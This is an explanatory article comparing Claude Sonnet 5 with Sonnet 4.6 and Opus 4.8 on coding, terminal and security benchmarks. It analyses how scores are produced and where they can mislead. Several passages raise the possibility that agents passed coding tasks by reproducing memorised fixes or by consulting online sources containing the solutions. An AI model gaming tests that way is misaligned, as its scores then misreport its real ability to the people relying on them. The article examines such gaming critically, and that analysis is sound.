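# Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on coding, computer use and autonomous tasks

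## The release, Anthropic's claims and how to read the scores

Claude Sonnet 5 is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and, with suitable tools, operate a computer. The American company Anthropic released it on 30 June 2026. Anthropic presented it as a marked improvement on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as nearly equal to Claude Opus 4.8, a larger and more expensive model. Both comparisons mostly concern tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps, such as fixing a program or finding a fact on the web.

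### The three models

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers. Sonnet is the middle tier, and Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 in its developer documentation as "the best combination of speed and intelligence". Most newcomers start with Sonnet, because Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 and then Sonnet 5 the default on its free and cheapest paid plans. Opus costs more per unit of text, and its product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends it for "serious coding and AI agents".

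Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026. Anthropic still advised customers to choose Opus for tasks that needed the deepest reasoning, such as restructuring a large codebase or coordinating several agents on one job. Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic called it "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor" and said it was working on models with many of the same capabilities at a lower cost. Sonnet 5 came out about a month later and fits that description.

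Anthropic's Fable 5 was stronger than all three models, but nobody could use it on the day Sonnet 5 launched. The US government restricted it on 12 June and lifted the restriction on 30 June, with access due to return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. This left Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's most advanced widely available model, as Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* described it, and so the natural comparison for Sonnet 5.

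Anthropic has since released newer Opus and Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, is dated 24 July 2026. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the new Sonnet as "a clear upgrade over Claude Sonnet 5". The company still sells Sonnet 5 but now lists it as a legacy model.

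### What Anthropic claimed

The launch announcement contains four claims that are easy to run together, and they commit Anthropic to very different amounts.

Anthropic's plainest claim is that Sonnet 5 is "a substantial improvement" on Sonnet 4.6 in reasoning, tool use, coding and knowledge work. That list doesn't include computer use, but Anthropic argued for an improvement there further down, using charts for OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, and BrowseComp, which tests web research. Based on those two charts, it called Sonnet 5 "a strict improvement over Sonnet 4.6".

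Anthropic then said that Sonnet 5's performance "is close to that of Opus 4.8, but at lower prices", a sentence that most coverage repeated. It set no threshold for "close" and did not say which tasks the claim applies to. Under its table of scores, it described Opus 4.8 as "a more generally capable model". It made one explicit exception, for cybersecurity, where Sonnet 5 is much less capable than the Opus models. Anthropic had not deliberately trained it in that field.

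Alongside the two charts, Anthropic made a weaker claim, that Sonnet 5's "higher-effort performance can match Opus 4.8 on some tasks". Read literally, this would be true if Sonnet 5 tied with Opus 4.8 on only a couple of tasks.

Anthropic's last claim is that Sonnet 5 can plan a job, operate a browser or a terminal, and work unsupervised as well as only larger models could a few months earlier. This compares it with unnamed older models, which are less capable than Opus 4.8. No single score measures autonomy, so the evidence has to come from long tasks and from early customers, who told Anthropic that Sonnet 5 finishes complex jobs where earlier Sonnet models stopped short and checks its own output without being asked.

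On the same day, Anthropic published a much longer technical document, the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, which reports the company's safety and capability tests. Its summary is less favorable than the announcement: "In almost all cases it trails our Opus and Mythos-class models." (Mythos is the family that includes Fable 5.) A few pages later, the card describes Sonnet 5 as having "near-Opus intelligence". These statements are compatible, since a model can trail another narrowly on nearly every test. But the announcement's wording suggests rough parity, unlike the card's summary.

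Anthropic made a similar claim in February, when it wrote that Sonnet 4.6 "approaches Opus-level intelligence". The current Opus model was then Opus 4.6. Anthropic has therefore promised near-Opus performance at two Sonnet launches in a row, the second time relative to a newer Opus. Readers can judge what "close" means only by the size of the gap on each test.

In a system card passage about cybersecurity, Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 more capable than Sonnet 5. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, quoted it on release day because it helps explain how Anthropic could release Sonnet 5 without the US government blocking it. Anthropic had already conceded that Sonnet 5 was weaker at cybersecurity, and the passage does not show how the models compare on coding or office work.

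Anthropic corrected both documents after publication. The first version of the announcement included a BrowseComp chart that used a simpler method than the company's usual one and understated Sonnet 5's performance. Anthropic replaced the chart on 30 June and revised the text around it. The claim that Sonnet 5 matches Opus 4.8 on some tasks is in that part of the page. Anthropic revised the system card on 10 July. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record by a service that tracks changes to companies' policy documents, describes a new changelog, an updated BrowseComp section with instructions for reproducing the test through Anthropic's public interface, and many spacing and punctuation changes. ConductAtlas mentions no other test in connection with the revision.

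Corrections like these are ordinary. Anthropic also added a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 within three weeks, after a better method of detecting cheating lowered that model's best single-agent BrowseComp score from 74.7% to 74.0%. The Sonnet 5 card gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 76.2% on the same test. For comparisons, it is therefore better to take an older model's score from the document that reports the newer model's, because the two are more likely to have been tested under the same conditions.

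### Agents, harnesses, tokens and effort

Most of the tests behind these claims evaluate agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a web browser and reading the results. Each cycle of acting and receiving a result is a turn. To fix a bug, an agent might open a file on one turn, change a line on the next, run the program's tests on a third, and go back to the file if they fail.

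A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out its commands, passes back the results and enforces limits on time and length. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and the model together. On OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic allows 100 actions per task and an agent that needs more fails, so the same model would score differently under a different limit.

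Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world when the agent finished. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader (the program or model that marks the attempt) should check for the reservation in the airline's database.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and Anthropic bills by the token. Token counts for the two Sonnets are not quite comparable because Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Anthropic estimates that it produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Both models can hold up to a million tokens at once, but at that rate Sonnet 5 can fit only a little over three quarters as much text as Sonnet 4.6.

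How many tokens a model spends on a task depends heavily on its effort level, a setting that runs from low through medium, high and xhigh to max. Anthropic says that at higher levels Claude thinks more often and more deeply, takes longer to answer and uses more of the customer's allowance. The "thinking" is text that the model generates for itself before it answers or acts. With adaptive thinking, the model determines how much of this text each step needs, and the effort level raises or lowers that amount. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both default to high effort.

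### What a percentage means, and how far to trust it

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next under identical conditions, because language models choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore make several attempts at each task. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over the runs. A stricter measure, Pass³, counts only the tasks that an agent solves on all three attempts. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. Pass³ may be more relevant to a company that wants to leave a job unattended.

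Averaging over several runs reduces the run-to-run error in a score. With a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the standard error is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Sonnet 5 scored 85.2% over five runs, or 2,500 attempts. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin at most about 1.4 points either way. The true run-to-run error is probably smaller, since agents pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time.

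However, repeating the tasks doesn't reduce the error that comes from which tasks were chosen. The 500 problems are a sample of all the programming that people might want done, and another 500 of the same kind could shift the score by up to about three points. Much of this error cancels out in the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks, which is one reason to look at gaps more than at absolute scores.

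The computers that run a test also introduce error into its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done through a terminal, under six settings for computing resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the tightest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts it kept from crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point the test became easier, because agents could install heavy software packages or run large test suites that had previously exhausted the memory. A similar experiment on SWE-bench, with up to five times the memory, changed scores by only 1.5 points.

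Anthropic concluded from this that differences below 3 points between agents "deserve skepticism" until the testers have documented and matched their setups. This rule of thumb is strict for two models that the same team ran on the same machines, but lenient for scores from different companies.

A percentage also means little unless the reader knows how hard the test is. Sonnet 5 scored 80.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later test of the same name, it scored 10.3% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%, according to Anthropic. Two models with similar scores on a test they both mostly pass can have very different scores on a harder one.

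### How Anthropic ran the tests, and who ran the others

Unless the card notes otherwise, Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 with adaptive thinking at max effort and default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, and averaged the scores over five trials. The model could normally take into account up to a million tokens of text at once (its context), though some tests set the limit as low as 300,000. BrowseComp allowed 10 million tokens in total. Sonnet 5 reached that total through context compaction, in which the harness replaced earlier work with a summary each time the context reached 200,000 tokens.

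Max effort is two steps above the default, so the headline scores are closer to a ceiling than to what customers get at the default setting. The same applies to Opus 4.8 wherever Anthropic ran it at max.

Several tests depart from the standard setup, sometimes in ways that affect the comparison. Sonnet 5 ran at xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Sonnet 4.6 ran at high. Sonnet 5's score on OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, is the mean of five trials, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had one trial each. Anthropic used high effort for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems because higher settings sometimes exceeded the token limit.

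Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside companies ran some of those that matter most to the comparison with Opus 4.8:

| Who ran the test | Tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on other people's tasks | SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming), OSWorld-Verified (computer use), BrowseComp (web research), Toolathlon and OfficeQA (office work), the public part of the Legal Agent Benchmark |
| Anthropic, on its own tasks | Real-World Finance v2 (financial analysis) |
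| Cursor, a maker of programming software | CursorBench (programming) |
| Artificial Analysis, an independent tester | GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase (professional work) |
| Zapier, which links business applications | AutomationBench (business processes) |
| Harvey, a legal AI company | The unpublished part of the Legal Agent Benchmark |

When an outsider runs a test, the developer can't tune the harness to suit its own model. If the tasks are also secret, as Zapier's and Harvey's are, they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. However, Anthropic still chose which outside results to include in its card.

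The card's main table of scores compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but leaves out Opus 4.8. Anthropic took the figures for the OpenAI and Google models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. Scores for Opus 4.8 appear in the announcement's table and, for some tests, later in the card, so a reader checking the central claim has to gather the three Claude models' scores from these places.

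### The share of the gap closed

Once the three scores are side by side, one number captures how far Sonnet 5 moved from the old Sonnet towards Opus:

share of the gap closed = (Sonnet 5 − Sonnet 4.6) / (Opus 4.8 − Sonnet 4.6)

A result of 0% means that Sonnet 5 scored the same as Sonnet 4.6, and 100% means that it matched Opus 4.8. The result is above 100% if Sonnet 5 beats Opus 4.8, and negative if it scores below Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.1%, Sonnet 5 63.2% and Opus 4.8 69.2%. The result is therefore (63.2 − 58.1) / (69.2 − 58.1) = 5.1 / 11.1, so Sonnet 5 closed about 46% of the gap between the other two models.

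Other measures based on the same three scores can make Sonnet 5 look better or worse. It solved 91% as many problems as Opus 4.8, which most people would call close, but it also failed on 19% more. The share of the gap closed has the advantage of including Sonnet 4.6, which already solved 84% as many problems as Opus 4.8 on this test.

This share is sensitive to errors in all three scores because it divides one difference by another. If each of the SWE-bench Pro scores were off by one point, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 64%. With a smaller gap, the share becomes almost useless. If Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by two points and Sonnet 5 gained one, the share would be 50%, but a one-point error in the Opus score alone would change it to 33% or 100%. When the gap is that small, the raw scores are a better guide.

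The calculation is also valid only if all three models were run on the same test in the same harness. For OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic fixed a fault in the tool that lets Claude zoom in on the screen and raised the limit on tokens per turn from 16,000 to 128,000. When it reran Sonnet 4.6 with these changes, it found that it had been underreporting that model's performance. Subtracting the old Sonnet 4.6 score from the new Sonnet 5 score would therefore have overstated the improvement between the models, because part of the difference came from changes to the harness.

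## Coding tasks in real software projects

All three Claude models have published scores on four tests of practical programming. Sonnet 5 closed 46% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and roughly 80% on CursorBench and ProgramBench. It scored higher than Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode. The tests measure different things, from passing hidden checks to writing code that a project's owners would accept. Auditors have found serious faults in the best known of the four.

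### From a bug report to a score

Every SWE-bench task is based on a real change to an open-source program. Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, where users report bugs or request features in short posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. The pull request usually includes new tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the edits work.

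Each task starts from the repository as it stood just before the programmer's fix. The agent gets this old code and a description of the problem, but not the fix or the new tests. It explores the code and makes its edits. When it stops, the harness saves the edits as a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, and then runs two groups of tests. The new tests, which failed on the old code, must now pass. Tests that passed before must still pass, to check that the edits didn't break anything else. If any test in either group fails, the agent gets no credit for the task.

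Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The agent can fix the crash in any way, as long as the program passes the hidden tests. Because nobody reads the code, grading takes little effort and is repeatable, but a clumsy patch that passes gets the same score as an elegant one.

### Four versions of SWE-bench

Anthropic reports scores on four versions of SWE-bench. Human engineers checked the 500 problems in Verified and judged them solvable. Pro draws on actively maintained projects, and its fixes are longer and change several files. Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages. Multimodal adds pictures to the issue, such as a screenshot of the bug or a sketch of the intended design, and Anthropic runs it in its own harness.

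| Version | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | – | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Pro | 58.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Multilingual | – | 78.3% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Multimodal | – | 28.1% | 34.5% | 38.4% |

The Opus 4.8 scores come from Anthropic's system card for that model. A dash means that the Sonnet 5 card has no Sonnet 4.6 score for that version. Pro is therefore the only one of the four versions with comparable scores for calculating the share of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 closed.

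Sonnet 5 trails Opus 4.8 on all four benchmarks, by 3.4 points on Verified, about 6 on Pro and Multilingual, and 10.3 on Multimodal. It also trails Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8, on all four, though only by about a point on Pro. The gaps to Opus 4.8 on Verified, Pro and Multilingual are all more than three times the standard error, so chance variation between runs can't explain them. On Multimodal, Sonnet 5 solved only 73% as many problems as Opus 4.8.

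Opus 4.8 also doesn't need its highest effort setting to stay ahead on Pro. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 at its lowest setting matched Opus 4.7's best score. Sonnet 5 at max effort is therefore about level with Opus 4.8 at low effort on this test.

### Broken tasks and remembered answers

OpenAI, which created the Verified set in 2024, abandoned it in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the set as increasingly contaminated, meaning that problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. Progress had also slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

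OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that could reject a correct solution. In the calendar example, a hidden test might require an error message with exact wording that isn't in the issue.

Multiplying those two percentages gives 16.4% of the whole set, or about 82 tasks. A model that solved everything else and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored higher, so both must have passed some of the faulty tasks. They may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or reproduced a memorized copy of the original fix, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. A 3.4-point difference this close to the top is also weak evidence of which model is better at programming.

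OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement but has since retracted that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 tasks in Pro's public set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Investigator agents then checked those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted check found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken.

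Some tests require details that the instructions leave out, and some instructions point the agent towards the wrong behavior, so good patches fail. Other tests check too little, so half-finished patches pass. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem for 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted check.

OpenAI isn't neutral, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, below both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the full set with a similar result, in which 15–24% of tasks were found to be unsolvable. Some tests required the agent to give a piece of code exactly the same name as the original programmer had.

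Broken tasks distort comparisons between models less than they distort individual scores. If all three Claude models score the same on the broken tasks, those tasks shrink every difference between the models by the same proportion. If 30% of the tasks are broken, which is OpenAI's figure, Sonnet 5's gain over Sonnet 4.6 on the sound tasks would be 5.1 / 0.7 = 7.3 points, and Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 would be 11.1 / 0.7 = 15.9 points. Sonnet 5 would still close 46% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 would widen from 6.0 to 8.6 points.

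This reasoning fails if one model is better than the others at getting through broken tasks, most obviously because it remembers the original fixes. If Opus 4.8 remembered more of them than Sonnet 5, part of its lead would come from memory rather than coding ability. Anthropic screens for memorized answers, but the SWE-bench section of the Sonnet 5 card gives no result for Sonnet 5 and refers readers to an earlier model's card for the method. Anthropic has also softened its description of Pro. In the Opus 4.8 card, it said the set had "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning that the reference solutions weren't publicly available. In the Sonnet 5 card a month later, it changed "no" to "reduced".

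### FrontierCode: would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even sound tests leave out much of what programmers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would not have added many of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests to a project's official code. The study came out before Sonnet 5, so it can't show whether Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 writes more acceptable code.

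FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, addresses that question more directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's general rules for testing, formatting and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a new human contributor would.

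The maintainers wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked some of them as blockers, faults for which they would refuse to merge the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The criteria cover more than whether the program works:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
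- The patch must stay within limits on which files it touches and how many lines it changes.
- A language model reads the patch and judges qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid the overly strict tests that undermine SWE-bench. When a task has many valid solutions, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose, and the harness then runs them as usual.

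The marking can be severe. One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text either way, so a SWE-bench test that checked only the printed output would have passed the patch. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the lines of one warning would end up in different places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

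#### How Sonnet 5 compares with Opus 4.8

Cognition reports results for three nested sets of tasks: Diamond (the hardest 50), Main (the hardest 100) and Extended (all 150). Anthropic reports scores of 38.8% for Sonnet 5 and 15.1% for Sonnet 4.6 on "FrontierCode v1", without naming the set. It is almost certainly Main, because the same row of the table gives GPT-5.5 25.5%, the same score Anthropic reported for it on Main in its earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

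Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main. If the sets match, Sonnet 5 beat it by 4.5 points with 38.8%, up from Sonnet 4.6's 15.1%. On release day, Cognition reported that Sonnet 5 had also beaten Opus 4.8 on Extended, where Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%.

Sonnet 5 leads by 4.5 points on Main and 2.0 on Extended, but with this many tasks and five runs of each, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 6 and 5 points. The two results also share 100 tasks, so the second adds little to the first. If both sets of scores come from the same runs, Sonnet 5 scored about 84% on the 50 easiest tasks and Opus 4.8 about 87%, which suggests that Sonnet 5's lead comes from the harder tasks. The safest reading is that Sonnet 5 roughly equals Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode, which is still a much better result for Sonnet 5 than on any version of SWE-bench.

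#### Why the gain over Sonnet 4.6 is so large

Sonnet 5 gained 23.7 points over Sonnet 4.6 here but only 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and the cause is unknown.

The all-or-nothing scoring rule magnifies improvements. If a task has five independent blockers, an agent that clears each one 69% of the time will clear all five only 16% of the time (0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16). At 83% per blocker, it will clear all five 39% of the time, so a gain of 14 points on each blocker becomes a gain of about 24 points on the task. SWE-bench is also all-or-nothing, but its tests all check how the program behaves, so a patch that gets the behavior right tends to pass them together.

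Blockers account for most of the lost marks. Cognition reports that Sonnet 5 cleared all of them in 57.6% of its attempts on Extended. Its score was 53.8%, so the patches that cleared every blocker earned about 93% of the available marks on average.

Sonnet 4.6 also had more room to improve on FrontierCode, where it scored 15.1%, than on SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 58.1%, but this can't fully explain Sonnet 5's larger gain on FrontierCode. Between the two Sonnets, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks rose by a factor of 1.2 on SWE-bench Pro and, if the FrontierCode score is treated as a success rate, by a factor of 3.6 on FrontierCode.

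Perhaps Sonnet 5 improved most in ways that SWE-bench doesn't measure, such as writing useful tests and leaving unrelated files alone. Early customers told Anthropic that it checks its own work without being asked, which may reflect the same change.

Some agents may also have looked up the answers. FrontierCode's tasks are private, but many derive from changes that anyone can find online. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the next version of the test allows legitimate internet use but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. Lu and colleagues mention no such rule for version 1, which produced the scores above. If Sonnet 5 found solutions this way more often than the other models, its score is too high, but the Sonnet 5 card doesn't report how often that happened.

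Cognition warned in its release-day post that the rankings might change slightly after adjustments to the test. Its public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so the 123% figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### CursorBench and APEX-SWE

Cursor draws the tasks in CursorBench from its own programmers' work and from other people's use of its code editor, and runs them in the same harness that its customers use. Sonnet 5 scored 61.2%, Sonnet 4.6 49% and Opus 4.8 63.8%, so Sonnet 5 closed 82% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that Sonnet 5 is close to Opus 4.8 on coding, because the tasks resemble what people ask a coding agent to do.

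*Claude Sonnet 5 Benchmarks Explained*, a blog post by the software company Vellum, cites a post in which Cursor gave Sonnet 5 a different score, 57%, and Sonnet 4.6 the same 49%. Using 57% would lower the share to 54%. Cursor tests models at several effort levels, so the two Sonnet 5 scores may come from different settings, but neither Vellum nor Anthropic mentions the difference. The card also omits the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

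Sonnet 5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on another outside test, a software engineering test called APEX-SWE. It is run by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create and mark work for AI developers. Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE* reports single-attempt scores of 43.7% for Sonnet 5 and 45.3% for Opus 4.8, both well below Fable 5's 65.5%.

Within its average, Sonnet 5 scored much higher on integration (54.3%) than on observability (33.0%). Integration involves connecting separate services into a working system, and observability involves tracing a fault through logs and similar records. Mercor notes that nearly every model it has tested scores lower on observability. It also gives Sonnet 4.5's observability score, 18.7%, but that model is older than Sonnet 4.6, so its score can't be used to calculate how much of the gap Sonnet 5 closed.

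### Rebuilding a program from scratch

The tasks so far involve changing existing code, but in ProgramBench the agent starts with no code. It gets a program's documentation and its binary, the version a computer can run but a person can't readily read, and has to write code that behaves the same way. It can run the binary to see what it does, but it can't use the internet or a decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into something like source code. The 200 programs range from small text utilities to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, a large video-processing system.

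More than 247,000 hidden tests compare the new program's behavior with the old one's. The test makers had agents generate them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs and recording what it does. Some of the tests are unreliable, so Anthropic left out the 34 programs whose original binary passed less than 90% of its own tests. For the other 166, it counted only tests that the original passes, so a perfect copy should score 100%.

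Large programs don't fit into one session, so Anthropic gave each model five successive episodes. At the start of each new one, the agent keeps the code that it has written but has a fresh context of up to a million tokens, rather like a programmer who returns to a project after forgetting everything except what is in the files. The published ranges run from the score after one episode to the score after five:

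| | After one episode | After five episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% |
| Sonnet 5 | 76% | 86% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the gap closed | 86% | 75% |

Sonnet 5 scored higher after one episode than Sonnet 4.6 did after five. This is perhaps the clearest sign in the coding tests that Sonnet 5 is better at long tasks, since Sonnet 4.6 had up to five times as much text to work with. Sonnet 5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrinks from 24 points to 12 over the five episodes, while Opus 4.8 stays 4 points ahead of Sonnet 5 throughout. After the fifth episode, that 4-point gap means Sonnet 5 fails 40% more tests than Opus 4.8.

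These percentages are the share of tests passed, so an agent could reach 86% without completing any program. A database that mishandles one query in seven, for example, would be useless in practice. The scores measure progress on a very large task better than they predict how often Sonnet 5 could complete one.

The Opus 4.8 figures also differ slightly between Anthropic's documents. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported 79–88% for a near-final version of the model and did not mention counting only the tests that the original program passes. Either difference might account for the extra point or two. The table above uses the Sonnet 5 card, which gives all three models' scores on the same set.

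### Finding and exploiting security flaws

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards block rebuilding a program from its binary because the task is so close to hacking, and Anthropic reported no separate ProgramBench score for that model. Among skills that depend on code, Sonnet 5 also trails Opus 4.8 the most in security work.

Anthropic and Mozilla developed a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take actions the software should forbid. Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. Anthropic ran 250 trials for each model with safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials, while Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 produced none.

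The gap in partial success is wider. Sonnet 4.6 got at least partway in 8.8% of trials, Sonnet 5 in 13.2% and Opus 4.8 in 68.8%. Sonnet 5 closed 7% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in partial success and none of it in complete exploits. Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 for such work and attributes the small rise to a general improvement in intelligence.

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of the tasks, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. With the default safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, Sonnet 5 scored zero.

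## Terminal tasks, and how the harness changes the score

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can get work done by typing commands into a terminal. Sonnet 5 scored nearly as well as Opus 4.8 on version 2.1, the current version when Sonnet 5 came out, but well below Opus 4.8 on two harder versions released since. Scores are easy to misread because changing the harness can move a model's score by more than the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

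### The tasks and the marking

Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, ranging from system administration to training small AI models. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, a test script and a container, which is an isolated computer environment with its own files and programs. The agent works inside the container, and when it stops, the script checks the results.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests AI models, gives the example of a task in which the agent has to train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 MB, classify at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews correctly and be saved in a particular folder. The agent will probably need several tries, since a more accurate model tends to be larger. It gets credit only if it passes every test, so an accurate classifier that exceeds the size limit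 scores zero.

Tasks also have time limits. The limit covers both the model's thinking and the running of its commands, so a slow agent can fail a task it was about to solve.

The test's maintainers released version 2.1 in May 2026 to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes, nine tasks had broken because they relied on outside software that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for a valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions contradicted the tests. One task's instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, for example, but its tests were written for a different query language.

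In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking barely changed. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, reports on its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results page that Sonnet 4.6 gained 6.6 points in one harness and 3.5 in another. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

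### Anthropic's run

Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 five attempts at each task, and it succeeded in 80.4% of the 445 attempts. Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.0% on the same infrastructure.

Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 at xhigh effort and Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Sonnet 4.6 has no xhigh setting, but Anthropic could have run both models at high or both at max. The mismatch probably favors Sonnet 5, because more thinking usually helps. This isn't certain, because more thinking also leads to more timeouts on a timed test, and Anthropic doesn't report either model's score at a second effort level.

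Other testers also found clear gains, but of different sizes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports a 9-point gain with Sonnet 5 at max effort. The maintainers found a gain of 16.1 points, and Vals AI found 17.2. Anthropic's 13.4 is near the middle of that range, so the unequal effort levels don't seem to have produced an outlier.

Anthropic chose mini-SWE-agent, a harness from Princeton, over Terminal-Bench's own harness, Terminus 2. Terminus 2 runs commands through tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session open in the background. Anthropic found that, at xhigh effort, the way Terminus 2 waits for commands to finish led to 2.7 times as many timeouts as in mini-SWE-agent. It decided against Terminus 2 because the extra timeouts make scores "noisier and less legible".

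That argument is reasonable, because a timeout is weak evidence about the model if the harness wastes the agent's time. But the choice also helps a model that thinks for a long time, as Sonnet 5 does at high effort, and Sonnet 5 may time out more often for customers who use a different harness.

Anthropic's other settings were fairly conservative. It kept the standard time limits and let each container use up to three times its memory allowance. In the company's earlier experiment, extra resources in that range mainly prevented crashes.

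### The mistaken claim that Sonnet 5 overtook Opus 4.8

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 at 74.6% in the Terminus 2 harness. Sonnet 5 scored 80.4% in a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. On release day, Vellum wrote that Sonnet 5 had moved past Opus 4.8 on terminal work, and mistakenly described the two scores as being "on the same harness".

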